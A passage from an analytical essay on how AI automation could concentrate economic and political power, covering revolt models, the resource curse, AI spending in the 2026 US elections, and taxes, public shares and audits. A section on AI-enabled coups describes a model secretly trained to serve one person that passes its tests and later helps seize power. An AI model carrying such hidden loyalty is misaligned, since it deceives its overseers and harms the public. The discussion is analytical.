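| Before automation | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Machines replace most work | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Revolts then succeed only one time in ten | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the elite has to hand over 30 to prevent a revolt. In the last row, it can keep everything, even though the poor are just as badly off. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it before it becomes serious, which would move a country towards the last row.

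The elite also compares the concession with the cost of using force. Conceding 30 is cheaper than putting down a revolt at a cost of 40, but not if automated police reduce that cost to 5.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply similar reasoning to coups against democracies. If voters take 40 from the elite in taxes and a coup would cost the elite 20, the elite gains from a coup. So automation could put an existing democracy at risk, because voters with low wages have more reason to vote for high taxes and owners have more to lose from them.

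The model treats the rich and the poor as two groups that each act together. But real revolts often fail because everyone would rather let others take the risk, and real elites disagree among themselves. The model helps show which quantities matter, but nobody can yet estimate them for a country with advanced AI.

### Officials and soldiers

A ruler can't personally arrest thousands of protesters, and so depends on soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues see two checks on the ruler's power in this dependence. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and the government has to avoid angering the people from whom it recruits them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building.

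Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group would no longer need thousands of people to go along with it. They describe three ways this might happen:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders even when these are illegal.
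- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The model passes its tests, the army adopts it, and it later helps them take power.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computer systems.

People could lose political power without mass unemployment. An army could automate much of its fighting while most people still had jobs, so political power might become concentrated before income did.

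People's political power depends heavily on whether office jobs or security forces are automated first. If office jobs go first, millions of angry people will still have votes and governments will still need human soldiers, so the people who lost their jobs would be in a good position to demand a share of the gains. If security forces are automated first, people could lose their jobs when they have little means of resisting.

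AI systems could also make coups harder, because a system designed to refuse illegal orders might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever decides what counts as an illegal order would have a good deal of power.

Civil servants also use discretion. A clerk may quietly delay a deportation she thinks is unjust, or take a bribe to delay a justified one. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government could be more efficient and less corrupt, which is one reason people may welcome it.

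### The intelligence curse

Countries that live on oil already receive large incomes that depend little on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago, compares artificial general intelligence with coal and oil rather than the plough or the steam engine, because developing it takes immense wealth and a few companies are likely to control it. Drago later expanded the idea with Rudolf Laine, and they argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would get little in return for educating, employing or supporting people, and would therefore stop doing so.

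In Equatorial Guinea, more than 70 percent of people lived in poverty even though the World Bank put income per head at more than $30,000 a year, about the same as South Korea's, according to an undated article in The National. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could sell oil, whereas South Korea had to become rich through its people's work.

One pair of countries can't show that oil is the cause. Michael Ross, a political scientist, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He suggested three mechanisms:

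1. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands.
2. They can pay for stronger security forces.
3. Oil wealth doesn't move people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

His article started a large debate and has almost 4,000 citations, according to Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparisons between countries can confuse the effect of oil with older differences. Suppose one country has been an autocracy since 1800 and finds oil in 1950, while its neighbour has long been a democracy and finds none. Oil and autocracy go together in this comparison, although the first country's politics didn't change when it found oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore used records going back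 as far as 1800 to see whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In general they did not, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and after that, oil made transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and a study that averages over two centuries can miss it.

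Norway is the usual counterexample. It has had a constitution since 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a national fund, spends only a small part of the fund each year and still pays for most of its budget with ordinary taxes. So it has never been a rentier state, which lives mainly on its resource. Norway shows that a democracy with a lot of oil can avoid becoming one, at least when its people still work and pay taxes.

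Government payments don't always prevent protest, either. *Slick operators*, Moritz's study of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman in the years after the 2011 Arab uprisings, challenges the assumption that oil and gas income determines their politics. A summary by CIRS, a research centre at Georgetown University in Qatar, describes more than 130 interviews and her doubts that these governments have simply bought off the public. Bahrain still had mass protests in 2011, and its government suppressed them after Saudi troops arrived to support it. Security forces matter more where payments don't prevent opposition.

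### How far the comparison with oil goes

AI could weaken people's position more than oil has, because it might replace workers whom an oil state still needs. Such a state has to pay teachers, clerks, police officers, soldiers and builders, even if it recruits many of them abroad.

On the other hand, the largest AI companies are in the US, an old democracy with a varied economy, which makes it more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. If Ross's later work is right that oil does harm when it gives rulers an income of their own, it should be somewhat reassuring that AI income goes to private companies and that legislators have to vote for any tax on it.

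In a typical oil state, the government controls the oil and has power over the people. Private ownership of AI creates a different risk, because a few companies could control the AI and have power over the government. A company can also train its next model in a country with lower taxes, whereas an oil field can't be moved.

The oil studies support only the limited conclusion that income independent of citizens' work can help an autocracy survive, especially when it goes directly to the ruler. There is much less evidence that such income destroys an established democracy, and none of the countries studied had a government that could do without people.

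### Objections

Rich countries spend a great deal on children and pensioners, who do little paid work, but this is weak evidence that governments look after people they don't need. Pensioners vote in large numbers, children will work later, and most of both groups have relatives whose work the economy needs. Support for people with severe lifelong disabilities is better evidence, because many of them will never do paid work and rich democracies still support them, though often not well. But they too have relatives with jobs and votes, and they are few enough that helping them costs everyone else little.

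The cost of supporting people who don't work would matter less in a much richer society. Suppose 90 workers each produce 1 and share it equally with 10 people who can't work, so that everyone gets 0.9. Each worker gives up a tenth of what she makes. Then machines raise total output from 90 to 900, and all of it goes to 10 owners. They could pay the other 90 people the same 0.9 each for a total of 81, or 9 percent of their income. Even fairly selfish owners might agree to that, and generous ones could pay much more.

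Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this and still worry. The 90 people would be comfortable but relatively disempowered, and their income would depend on the owners' continued goodwill or on a government able to tax the owners. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could also have afforded to be generous, but they were not.

Voting rights don't depend on what anyone produces, and a retired cleaner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a government that needs its citizens less would lose less by taking their rights away. That is plausible, but somebody would still have to want to abolish elections and get past courts, rival politicians and officials who might object. The argument therefore depends heavily on government itself being automated, since judges and officials who can refuse to cooperate would protect voting rights even if most voters had no job.

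People could also stay in charge of the AI systems. jesswhittles finds the argument persuasive but says it assumes that people can't stay in charge, that AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, and that most valuable work will be automated. She calls these assumptions debatable but reasonable. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, shareholders and elected governments can direct them, and the claim that no human will hold power becomes much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues answer that firms and countries that insist on human control may lose out to those that don't. Even if they are wrong, a few people could still direct the systems at everyone else's expense.

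A reader of jesswhittles's post objects that there is no fixed list of human abilities for machines to take over. Nobody read 10,000 years ago or programmed computers 500 years ago, so people with AI may learn to do things we can't imagine now. That may be true, but machines might learn the same things soon afterwards, so the objection holds only if people keep finding valuable work faster than machines can master it.

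Perhaps the largest weakness is that Kulveit and colleagues don't say how far dependence on people would have to fall before people's influence fell too. A labour share of 30 percent might or might not be enough to keep governments responsive. They suggest measuring things such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. If the first two rose for years while governments responded to ordinary people as much as before, that would be evidence against their argument.

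### AI money in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and their investors already try to turn money into political influence. In May 2025 the industry promoted a clause in a US budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 that July, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

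The industry then turned to elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports light federal regulation. As a super PAC, it can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026).

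A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and also gets much of its money from the AI industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has barred such money from being spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

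The next table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races undecided) | 10 |

Gage counts only $72.3 million for all AI-focused groups, using federal records that were still incomplete and that leave out state races.

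Many of the candidates behind Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost all three. The network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

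The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. Later that month, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

Public First's better results in close races don't show that its spending worked, either. Gage notes that the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans it backed mostly lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Two smaller groups together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost, but most were also Republicans.

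Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Still, blocking new laws is easier than passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Leading the Future may therefore influence Congress mainly by preventing laws from passing, which is hard to attribute to anyone's donations.

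The two networks' combined $117 million is small for this industry, equal to about 95 minutes of AI capital spending at Citadel Securities' figure of $650 billion a year. Elon Musk, who also owns a large part of an AI company, put more than $445 million into the elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of his spending supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Money on that scale evidently can't win every election, but a few wealthy people could spend far more next time.

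Voters also decided some questions about AI directly, backing restrictions or rejecting new construction in 44 of 45 local data centre votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. Campaigners had talked mostly about noise, electricity bills and the environment, so these results are weak evidence of what people think about losing work or power to AI. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

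This shows that voters can defeat rich opponents when they care about an issue, but it happened in a country that still depends on its people's work and taxes. It doesn't show whether voters could do the same if the economy no longer needed them. Being needed can give people influence. After Bores lost, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he backed out of giving it another $25 million. OpenAI can't easily do without its researchers at present, but if AI systems did their work, Brockman would have had less reason to listen to them.

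## Measures to keep people's income, ownership and influence

People can press for a secure income, a share in the machines and a say in how firms use them while governments still need their taxes and companies still need their work. Most proposals address only one of the ways power could become concentrated, so a country could adopt one and remain exposed to the others. Some would also be easy to undo once people had lost the power to object.

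### Tax revenue when labour's share halves

Nearly all these measures cost money, and most government revenue now comes from taxes on wages. Payroll and income taxes together make up about 85 percent of US federal revenue, but roughly a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore puts labour's share at about three quarters. A RAND working paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), puts it at 84 percent. That is close to the total for both taxes, so it probably includes tax on investment income.

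Suppose an economy has an income of 100, and the government taxes labour at 25 percent and capital at 12.5 percent. Labour then provides three quarters of the revenue, as in the US.

| | Before | After labour's share halves |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 70 |
| Tax on labour | 15 | 7.5 |
| Tax on capital | 5 | 8.75 |
| Total revenue | 20 | 16.25 |

Revenue falls by 19 percent, and would fall further if owners didn't pay some tax on the income that workers lose. Federal revenue was $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to CRFB's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP*, so a 19 percent loss would be almost $1 trillion a year. The government could close the gap by raising the tax on labour from 25 to 37.5 percent, raising the tax on capital from 12.5 to about 18 percent, or adding a tax of about 6 percent on consumer spending.

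The loss would be larger if capital paid less tax than this. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that the effective tax rate is about 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software. If all capital paid 5 percent, revenue in the example would fall from 17 to 11, or by 35 percent.

Economic growth could make up for the tax revenue lost when labour's share of income falls. The think tank ITIF (2026) calculated how much that share would have to fall in a year to reduce tax revenue, and concluded that governments shouldn't redesign their taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. The tax rates in the table support the calculation. With 2 percent growth, labour's share would have to fall by more than 3 percentage points in a single year to reduce revenue. In the US, the share going to employee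 compensation fell by about six and a half points in total between 1970 and 2024.

But steady revenue may not be enough, because government spending tends to grow with the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* that the US spending Congress sets each year, and spending on many benefit programmes, has kept pace with GDP for at least three decades. They also calculate how federal debt over the next 30 years would depend on who receives the gains from AI. If AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and everyone gained in proportion, debt would end up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than otherwise. If the same gains all went to the richest fifth of people, who pay higher tax rates, debt would be 49 points lower. It would also be 49 points lower with twice the extra growth but all the gains going to capital, because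 the lower tax rate on capital income cancels the benefit of the faster growth.

The Yale Budget Lab found a similar effect over a shorter period. In its rapid-growth scenario, AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, and the gain would be about twice as large if the shares of income going to labour and capital stayed at their 2026 levels, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). In another report, described by Fortune (2026), the Lab warns that AI could fully reverse the rise in US debt only if the government gave no extra support to displaced workers.

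### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose moving taxes from labour to consumption, and later to capital. (Korinek, whose model of people and machines competing for land came up earlier, also has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) They show that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, is:

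labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 percent, taxes on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output. At a labour share of 30 percent, the maximum drops to 26 percent and requires a tax rate of 87 percent. All levels of US government together now collect about 25 percent of GDP, so wage taxes alone could then barely match their current revenue.

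A consumption tax also reaches people who live on their wealth. If the tax adds 25 percent to every price, someone with 100 to spend can buy goods worth 80 and pays 20 in tax, whether the 100 came from wages or a fortune. A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a single 20 percent levy on all existing wealth. It doesn't make saving less attractive, because the money loses the same fifth of its value whenever the owner spends it. A yearly tax on investment income, by contrast, takes a larger share the longer the money stays invested. At a return of 5 percent, 100 grows to 432 in 30 years, but only to 243 if the government takes two fifths of the return each year.

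Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all existing US taxes. People with low incomes spend most of what they have, so the tax would take a larger share of their income, but the government can give the money back in equal payments. If one person spends 400 and another 40, a 25 percent tax collects 100 and 10, and each of them gets 55 back. Governments could also tax the difference between a person's income and savings, at rates that rise with the amount. Retired people have a fair objection to the switch, since many of them already paid income tax on the money they saved and would be taxed again when they spend it.

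The first of two larger problems for anyone worried about power is that the tax doesn't apply to fortunes until their owners spend them. Anna, the saver in the earlier example, would pay less tax than Ben for 44 years while her fortune, and the influence that comes with it, grew far larger than his.

Household spending may also shrink relative to the economy. If it fell from two thirds to 30 percent of output because most resources went into building more machines, raising 25 percent of output would require a consumption tax of 83 percent. Korinek and Lockwood call this the second stage, in which autonomous AI systems absorb much of what the economy makes. The government would then have to tax the systems' capital directly, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future,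 often put at around 4 percent a year.

Suppose the systems' capital is 1,000 and grows by 10 percent a year. A government that takes all the growth gets 100 every year. If it takes 4 percent of the capital instead, it gets only 40 in the first year, but the capital still grows by 6 percent a year, and after 16 years the tax brings in more than 100. A government can use the formula to work out how much to take, but not how to collect it from systems that no person controls. If people lose their leverage first, this part of the plan fails.

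The two stages also help sort proposals for special AI taxes. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, and governments could add it to an existing sales tax. A tax on chips or robots is a tax on investment, which Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid until the second stage. The automation tax discussed earlier is meant instead to make firms count the sales that their layoffs cost others. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* also favors improving taxes on capital income in general over singling out AI. Michel, who opposes AI taxes, argues that even a 100 percent tax would raise less than the federal deficit, which was $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, and that development would move abroad.

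### Cash payments

Cash payments are the most direct answer to falling wages. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about 60 percent of current federal revenue. In an economy five times as large with the same tax rates, the same payments would take about 12 percent of revenue. The programme could therefore become much more affordable as the economy grows, provided the government can still tax whoever receives the income.

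Some people would prefer to pay only those who work, so that people stay busy and connected to others. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports this only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as daily structure or a more stable country. Otherwise, people are better off getting the money and choosing for themselves whether to work.

Taxpayers can block cash payments before they start, and any later government can cut them. Payments protect people's standard of living only as long as someone has a reason to keep making them. Recipients without jobs cannot strike, so they can do little to defend the payments besides vote and protest.

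### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose redistributing wealth itself through a high tax on capital, imposed in every country at once, with rates that rise with a person's fortune. They accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would distort the economy less, but they expect it would eventually leave nearly all capital with a few people. In their view, spreading ownership is the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy, and without that benefit the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally.

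Full automation would weaken the argument that high taxes discourage work, since society would no longer need to reward people for working hard. It would strengthen the argument that taxes discourage saving, because less saving would then mean slower growth. If owners reinvest everything at a 10 percent return, their capital grows 117-fold in 50 years. If a tax takes 2 percent of that capital each year and people spend the proceeds, it grows only 47-fold. Everyone might still be far richer than today, but total capital would be 60 percent smaller than without the tax.

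The other difficulty is that owners can avoid a tax by building new machines in another country, even though few existing machines can be moved quickly. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and she sends all new investment to the other. If she earns 5 percent a year, the second country will have twice as much of her capital as the first in about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this takes less than a year. She could also build in international waters or in space.

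Today's tax havens stay small because they have few workers. A haven with a large robot workforce could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, and perhaps threaten them. So every large country has a reason to want the tax agreement, but a single country could block it by staying out. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will be good at monitoring and enforcing such agreements, but admit this hope is tenuous.

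Albrecht replies that even under a perfect global agreement, owners could avoid the tax by saving less. In his standard growth model, people invest only if they earn a certain return after tax. Suppose that return is 5 percent, and output is the square root of machines times workers.

| 100 workers | No tax | Half of capital income taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Return before tax | 5% | 10% |
| Machines | 10,000 | 2,500 |
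| Output | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wage per worker | 5 | 2.50 |
| Tax revenue per worker | 0 | 1.25 |

The tax halves wages because it leaves workers with a quarter as many machines. Even if workers receive all the revenue, each one's income falls from 5 to 3.75. Albrecht adds that the more easily machines can replace labour, the more a tax shrinks the capital stock. A capital tax would therefore be especially hard on workers if robots multiply and move freely, as Trammell and Patel expect.

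If savers are that responsive, the objection is strong for the next few decades, but it becomes much weaker once wages are a negligible part of income. The tax could then take little from workers' pay, though it would still slow growth. Albrecht also grants that the government could tax consumption or land instead. Land can't move or shrink in response to a tax, but Trammell and Patel note that a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than they earn, which is now about 5 percent of income.

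They also suggest more modest measures. Inheritance taxes may reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do, since about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Governments could tax large inheritances, add to small ones and give every child a sum at birth. Governments could also help small savers pool their money to invest as large investors do, or require everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, which would keep Anna's wealth from growing so far beyond Ben's.

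### Public funds and shares for everyone

A government can also give the public part ownership of the machines. A public fund that owns a tenth of all companies is arithmetically similar to a 10 percent tax on profits. But Dynan and colleagues note that the two could differ in how easily companies avoid paying, how well the policy survives politically and how much people feel they share the same interests.

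Ownership is a kind of insurance. In the earlier example with 100 workers, wages stay at 100 while output grows from 200 to 1,000. A 25 percent tax on wages brings in 25 both times, while a fund that owns a tenth of the machines receives 10 at first and 90 later, without a new law. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns ordinary returns. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues suggest that the US buy a modest amount of shares now and more later if necessary.

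The government has to pay for the shares, though, and their price already reflects what investors expect from AI. Korinek and Lockwood mention two private alternatives. The first is a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. A company can refuse to sign, and one that has signed may try to get out of the promise when the sums are huge. The second is Universal Basic Capital, which would give everyone shares of their own.

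A public fund can spread the returns on capital without giving people their own shares or a guaranteed payment. Norway's oil fund holds on average about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, but the state owns the fund, and Norwegians benefit through public services instead of personal shares. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending.

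The payments Alaskans receive come from a fund, but they are closer to a transfer than a share. A government can end a transfer by leaving it out of the next budget, but to take away a share it has to seize property. The owner can then go to court and may be entitled to compensation. Shareholders can also vote at company meetings and leave their shares to their children. Owners of large holdings have a reason to defend small shareholders, since a state that seizes small holdings could seize large ones next.

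If people can sell their shares, they may end up without them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for stakes in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up with much of the industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, and so would the limit on yearly spending that Trammell and Patel consider for people with little capital. Both measures make a share less like ordinary property and leave its owner more dependent on whoever runs the scheme.

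When shares are spread over millions of people, each person has little control. Small owners need someone to vote on their behalf, and anyone who voted for the whole population would be among the most powerful people in the country. A fund could let members choose among several competing representatives, though most members might never make a choice.

### Rules for agents that buy

Money and shares don't help people much if software spends their income badly or in someone else's interest. A duty of loyalty would require a shopping agent to put its user's interests before those of its maker or the sellers, as the law already requires of trustees. The manufacturer of a refrigerator that orders milk could then no longer take a hidden commission for preferring one dairy. Regulators could test for disloyalty by checking whether an agent's choices change when the same products appear in different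 positions, as Allouah and colleagues did, or when a seller pays the agent's maker.

A ban on commissions would probably make people pay for their agents directly, and those who could pay more might get better ones. Companies that provide both an agent and a marketplace have the most to lose from the ban and would fight it. A duty of loyalty also helps only people who have money to spend, so it makes wages or shares more useful but can't replace them.

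*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines markets in which agents trade with one another. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, call such a market a sandbox economy, and call it permeable if events inside it easily affect the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate design, agents will join existing markets. A failure could then spread as fast as the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in US share prices.

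One way to separate the agents' market from the human economy is to give agents their own currency and limit its conversion into money. A crash among agents that bid for computing time would then wipe out tokens instead of savings. Tomašev and colleagues don't want complete separation, because a market with no connection to the human economy would be useless. They also warn that no single company or country controls how connected the two are. A firm that kept its agents inside the separate market would lose business to one that didn't, so the rules need broad agreement.

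They suggest holding auctions within such a market in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Maria and Tom each get 100 tokens, and the auction offers one computer slot tonight and one next week. Maria has a deadline, so her agent pays 70 for tonight's slot. Tom can wait, so his agent pays 10 for next week's. Maria ends up with tonight's slot and 30 tokens, and Tom with next week's slot and 90. Neither wants to swap, so the result passes Dworkin's envy test.

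Equal budgets work only if nobody can top them up. If Tom could buy 10,000 more tokens with his savings, he could take both slots. So the auction has to stop people from trading tokens for money, and the more useful the market becomes, the more people will pay to get around that rule. The design also equalises access only to what the auction offers, such as computing time or data. The people who own the computers keep their wealth and can decide how much to auction.

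Tomašev and colleagues raise two further problems. A more capable agent may get more from the same budget, as the stronger model did in Anthropic's trading experiment. People who have no agent, or don't want one, are not represented.

Someone could also claim thousands of budgets by inventing thousands of people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human. BrightID verifies people through their links to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin by scanning their irises. Agents would also carry signed credentials, such as a marketplace's record of completed sales, and regulators could revoke these credentials or ban trade with unregistered agents. Whoever issues credentials decides who may take part, so the system protects people only if they can challenge a refusal or go to another issuer.

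### Audits of AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to regulate the checking of AI, mainly for safety. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so any of the six can stop complying without breaking a law.

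Audits like these do little to reduce economic concentration. An auditor can find a model safe even if one person owns the company, the model has replaced half the workers in an industry, and nobody reads what it produces. Audits could even slightly favour large companies, because a $2 million audit would take 20 percent of a start-up's annual revenue of $10 million but only 0.01 percent of a large company's $20 billion. Requiring audits only for the largest developers avoids this.

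They do bear on the third premise, because they mean that some people outside the companies still know how to examine AI systems. Auditors have more power if a failed audit stops a release, which lets them refuse like the clerk who won't release a payment, than if it only leads to a report that the company can ignore. An auditor also has less reason to object if the company chooses her, pays her and can replace her next year.

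A law aimed at the loss of human checking could require hospitals or banks to record which decisions a person approved and how much time that person had to review them. It could also have inspectors plant known mistakes in the work. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. If reviewers approve 70 out of 100 planted mistakes, their approval is weak evidence that the work is correct, even if a person officially checked everything.

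### What would survive a loss of leverage

All these measures need courts and officials to enforce them, so it is safest for people to adopt them while they still have influence. Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive even if most people's work became useless, because the ability to destroy things also gives people power. They expect AI to give more people that ability and suggest that, with some imagination, a society could spread this power widely enough to give everyone a say.

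This is a frightening basis for equality. Governments would have good reason to use AI to find and disarm anyone who made such threats, and if they failed, one angry person could harm millions. It seems safer to keep people in positions where they can refuse an order without hurting anyone. For example, a country could limit how much of its police and army it automates, or require a judge to approve certain uses of force. Security would then be slower and more expensive, and a government that feels threatened by a rival may not accept that.

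Among the economic measures, personal shares would probably last longest, because many owners would have a common interest in defending them. Cash payments would be the easiest to cut, and a global capital tax would be the hardest to introduce. But a government that no longer needed its citizens and could ignore its courts could end any of these measures.

### Statistics to watch

Several of the changes would show up in statistics before they became hard to reverse, but the available data cover income much better than purchases or checking.

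| What to measure | Collected now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, every quarter in the US |
| Who owns shares and other wealth | Yes, the Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates |
| Hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Partly, from private payroll records and household surveys |
| AI's share of purchases by value | No |
| Share of work that people check | Only in parts of the software industry |
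| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | No |

Labour's share of income can change for many reasons, so it is more informative alongside the ownership data. A fall might not make income more concentrated if the poorest half of households were acquiring more stock, but if they still owned 1 percent of publicly traded shares, the first and fourth premises would both be coming true. The payroll records could give an earlier warning, because firms can stop hiring long before total wages fall.

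To measure how many purchases agents make, payment companies would have to record whether a person or an agent chose the product, and on whose behalf. Statistics offices could then separate purchases for families, such as groceries, from purchases for firms, such as computing time. Purchases that an agent chose and a person approved with a click would need a separate category. Otherwise, companies could make the figure for agent purchases look low by adding an "approve" button.

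To measure human checking, statisticians could start with a few professions and ask what share of AI-made work a qualified person had examined before anyone used it. They would also need to plant mistakes in some of the work to find out whether people were really checking it. A fall in the share would be less worrying where reliable tests had replaced human checking than in medicine or pensions.
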